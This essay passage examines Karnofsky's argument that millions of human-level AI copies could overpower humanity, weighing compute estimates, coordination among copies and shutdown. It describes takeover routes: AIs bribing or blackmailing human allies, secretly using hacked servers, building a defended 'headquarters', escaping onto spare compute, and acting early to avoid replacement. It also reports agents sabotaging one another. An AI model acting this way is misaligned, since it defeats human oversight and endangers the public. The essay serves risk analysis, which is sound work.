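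This estimate may be too high, because a model can use more words than a person to do the same job. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, whereas an hour of human thought comes to about 30,000. If each copy has to do as much work as a person, the range drops to between 100,000 and 6 million copies. Both ranges are rough, since they combine one company's training run with another company's running costs. They also assume that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, which they usually don't.

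The computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach Karnofsky's $10^{30}$ operations in about 2030, six years ahead of his date. It may take longer, because the industry's spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that speeding up chip production enough to sustain the trend would require dramatic economic changes.

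A company can also use more chips than it needed for one training run, so a better approach is to count the chips directly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to run its models. Those chips could do as much work as about 7 million people (90 percent confidence interval: 400,000 to 300 million), but only on tasks that AI could already do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, which is closer to Karnofsky's method, gives only about 100,000 workers.

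The estimate also goes out of date quickly. It assumed that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, including those used for training and research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the total at 1.7 million for 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023. If nothing else changed, that would raise the estimate from 7 million workers to about 11 million.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates how many agents the AI chips made worldwide from 2025 through 2027 could run at once, based on the supply of the fast memory those chips need. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents for the most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion.

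| Estimate | Computing power it counts | How many could run |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | One training run, around 2036 | About 300 million copies for a year |
| Karnofsky's sum with 2025 figures | One training run the size of Grok 4's | About 100,000 to 19 million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | Equivalent of about 7 million workers |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | Chips made worldwide, 2025–2027 | 33 to 171 million leading agents, or 1.9 billion cheaper ones |

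By the end of 2027, the world may have enough chips to run between a tenth and a half of Karnofsky's 300 million copies. Those chips will belong to many owners, who will run many different models. The figures also count running time, not useful work. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models, while people accounted for 1.4 trillion. Most of what the agents processed was text they had already processed before. Running more copies of an agent also doesn't make it more capable, so if it runs a shop at a loss, a million copies will do the same.

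### What copies have besides numbers

Unlike people, AI copies don't sleep or take weekends off. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as about four employees. On that basis, Li and Bye equate their leading agents with 140 to 700 million full-time workers.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve:

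- They can take in and produce information very quickly. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster on faster hardware, or work on more lines of thought in parallel.
- They can have a much larger working memory than people, and can memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while they are running.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they remember, and can pause, back up and restore them.
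- They can share what they learn, in some cases by directly combining the changes that learning makes to their weights.

Karnofsky's argument depends most on the fact that an AI can be copied exactly. A company that needs a thousand human accountants has to train a thousand people, but if it can teach one AI to do accounts, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. If one copy later finds a better method, the others can have it within minutes.

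Shared experience isn't quite as good as one's own, though. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching somebody else act may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. Likewise, people in the nexiom experiment did much worse when they could only watch another person's tests. A finished model's weights also tend to stay fixed, so today's copies mostly learn from one another by reading notes.

An AI's owners can run fewer copies of it so that each one thinks faster. The *Compute Forecast* for the scenario AI 2027 projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. The copies in the scenario are superintelligent, but owners can exchange number for speed at any level of ability. A million copies at that speed do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed, and each can finish a year's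 worth of human thinking in about a week. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with millions of members working 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

Similarity is also a weakness for copies of a model, because they tend to have the same biases and blind spots and so are likely to try the same ideas. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that two factories produce twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery are no better than one. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, because a neural network is easier to change than a brain.

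### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky's argument only works if the AI systems cooperate with one another against people. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* compares these systems to a colony of "ems", exact computer emulations of one human brain. Ems would have identical values, so they might be extraordinarily good at coordinating.

Identical values don't always lead to cooperation. If every copy wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, the copies want the same thing. If every copy wants to keep *itself* running, they are rivals for the same chips, just as two people who both love money may fight over it. Instructions can divide them too. When Anthropic gave three agents on the same Claude model conflicting orders, they sabotaged one another's work. (Agents running on a more advanced model nearly always made peace in the end, which is some evidence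 that coordination improves with ability.)

Copies also behave differently in different situations. In Palisade Research's chains of self-copying agents, one open model never refused to copy itself at the second step but refused in most runs at the third, although the copies had the same weights.

This matters a great deal for a secret plan. Suppose a million copies are plotting against humanity, and each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of warning somebody. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody gives the plot away is

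$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{22{,}000}.$$

A conspiracy of a million people would fail because someone would talk. Copies are less independent than people, so if one keeps quiet, the others probably will too. But their similarity also helps their owners, who can put one copy in a staged situation, see whether it joins a plot, and learn something about all the others. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool most of them.

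Cooperation among AI systems from different companies is a much stronger assumption than cooperation among copies of one model. Critics of Karnofsky usually object that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single AI could defeat the rest. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power won't help if the AI systems on all sides have more in common with one another than with people, and join forces. That could happen, since developers use similar methods and train on similar text. But if the systems don't join forces, a million rogue copies might face a hundred million other agents that are helping people find them.

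Rivalry could also push an AI to act too early. If its owner is about to replace it with a model that has different aims, its best chance may be to act now, even if it is likely to fail. A failed attempt would give people a reason to tighten security and study what went wrong, which would make the next attempt harder. This is reassuring only if people act on the warning faster than developers build stronger AI.

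### Whether owners would run so many

Companies have a reason to run as many copies as they can sell. If an AI can do a job for less than people charge, its owner can rent another chip and take on another job, and will keep doing so until chips become too expensive or customers run out.

There might not be enough paid work for all these agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power did paid work at current prices, AI companies would take in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has recently grown faster than that of any companies their size in history, but on that trend it will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes the opposite problem, a shortage of computing power in which the best models become more expensive and everyday users switch to smaller ones.

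Either way, the number of AI workers will probably keep growing. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, partly because each chip could serve more of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if the trends of the past decade continued for another decade, people could run about ten billion copies for every copy they can run now. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, a shortage of computers won't keep the number of AI workers small for long.

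No single company is likely to control most of the copies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The copies are therefore less likely to act together than in Karnofsky's example, where one company starts with all 300 million.

### Whether people could shut them down

An AI copy needs a computer to run on, and people can switch computers off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems. He thinks they would need at least one "headquarters", a place with servers that people couldn't or wouldn't shut down, and he suggests several ways they could get one.

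The copies could recruit human allies by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and have those allies rent servers in their own names. They could exploit security flaws to secretly use a company's servers while the servers seemed to be doing normal work. If they already operated large numbers of military drones, they might defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government. Any of these could give the copies a headquarters, where they would make money and build up weapons and allies until attacking it looked too dangerous.

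Nobody could hide a headquarters large enough to run 300 million AI workers. By Epoch AI's central estimate, each H100-equivalent did the work of about 15 people, so that many workers would need about 20 million such chips. That is nearly thirty times as many as the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list has.

Ten thousand AI workers would need only about 700 chips, which would use about as much electricity as 850 American homes. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $12 million a year. A business could rent that many without attracting attention, and chips keep getting more efficient. But a medium-sized company has about ten thousand workers of ordinary ability, and companies of that size don't overpower countries. The hidden group would have to grow much larger, which would make it easier to find.

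Recruiting allies is also risky for an AI without superhuman charm. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help AI systems take over, and one in 100 would report the offer to the police. An AI that approached people at random would prompt about 100 calls to the police for each ally it gained. It could do better by choosing people carefully or by hiding its purpose. Plenty of people would rent a server for a client who paid well and said it was for financial trading. So an AI with ordinary social skills could probably find helpers, but would struggle to find many who knew what they were helping with.

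Copies that people run openly may be harder to shut down than hidden ones, because people will depend on them. If AI agents handled a country's payments, deliveries and power stations, switching them all off could do more damage than whatever the government was trying to stop. Officials would want strong evidence before they gave the order, and the evidence might stay ambiguous for a long time.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from obeying to fighting very quickly once they think they can win. The comparison is less favourable to the AI systems than it seems, because much of a population may hope for a change of government, while nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover. Governments that usually distrust one another would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, though they might still be slow, as they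 have been with other global problems.

Karnofsky thinks that running only a few copies wouldn't remove the danger, because large amounts of computing power would then be free for an AI to use. The researcher Carl Shulman has compared this unused computing power to dry tinder. A single AI that escaped could rent or break into some of it, copy itself, and make money to rent more. This would require skill at both self-replication and acquiring resources. Small open models have already copied themselves in tests, but AI agents have been much worse at making money.

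### Whether a population is still "human-level"

One reader of *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* objected that its AI wasn't human-level. The reader called an AI with the combined brainpower of humanity, perfect coordination, and as large a speed advantage over people in thinking as computers have in arithmetic "literally a superintelligence". The same reader thought a human-level AI might instead run fifty times slower than a brain, and stay that slow for decades.

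At that speed, an AI would need fifty years to do what a person does in one, and 300 million copies would do only as much work as 6 million people. Speed is therefore a separate assumption that needs its own evidence, as the objection says. But evidence from language models suggests that AIs would not be that slow. Language models already write much faster than people do, and an agent can delete thousands of files before its owner notices.

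Whether the copies together count as superintelligent depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues say that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of copies. To meet their standard, the copies would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They would have to do so on virtually any task, and perhaps ten times as fast. Enough copies of a first-rate scientist might meet that standard. Copies of an average adult probably wouldn't, because many tasks need an expert, however many non-experts are available.

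Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, and colleagues wrote in 2025 that an AI that only imitates humans might surpass human abilities just by copying itself. A company of ordinary engineers, accountants and machinists can build an airliner, which no individual could do alone. If that counts as going beyond human ability, humans already do it routinely, and copies of a human-level AI could too.

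A developer can turn a single human-level AI into Karnofsky's population by renting more computers, without making the model any smarter. The child argument therefore gains little if that population counts as a superintelligence. Someone who relies on step 6, that an AGI at or below human level need not be dangerous, could correctly say that only the population is dangerous, not the single AI. But a test that finds a model no more capable than a person still can't show that running a hundred million copies of it is safe.

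### Copies of a child

Karnofsky's argument is about AI copies as capable as skilled adults. A population of copies with only a young child's ability would be very different, and how much it could do would depend on the task.

Some work is easy to divide among many copies. A four-year-old can usually tell whether a photograph shows somebody in a yellow hat. A million copies of an AI at that level could check a billion photographs in an afternoon, at a thousand each. A government could use them to follow a protester through a city's security cameras, without any copy needing to understand what the search was for.

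Designing a new weapon doesn't divide this way, because each step depends on understanding the ones before. A million four-year-olds can't do it together, since none of them can do the hard parts or tell whether another has got them right. Having to work in sequence also limits able researchers, though far less than children. Trammell imagines a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then look for more.

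A crowd can sometimes make up for low ability by making many attempts. If a million copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. This works for guessing a password, because the computer shows at once which guess was right. It doesn't work if each copy's chance is zero, as it is for a four-year-old trying to prove a calculus theorem. It also doesn't help much if nobody in the crowd can recognise a good answer. A million children might produce one sensible business plan by luck, but they couldn't pick it out.

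Voting has a similar limit. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, a majority of 101 independent copies will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time. Copies of one model also aren't independent, so a vote won't correct a mistake they all make, such as misreading a picture in the same way.

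Many weak workers can do more if someone capable organises them. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced huge tables of logarithms using dozens of workers who only had to add and subtract. A few mathematicians had chosen the formulas, and a second small group had turned them into simple sums. Many child-level copies could likewise become dangerous if a capable person, a stronger AI or well-written software gave each copy a job it could manage. The copies couldn't easily organise themselves, so a takeover by child-level AI alone is very unlikely, however many copies there are. Misuse by a capable person does become more serious as the number grows.

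Many copies of an AI could cause harm by accident, even if nobody coordinated them. Suppose people put child-level agents to work on simple office jobs, and each job has a one-in-a-million chance of ending with a deleted database. One agent doing a hundred jobs a day would cause an accident about once every 27 years on average, while a million such agents would cause about a hundred a day.
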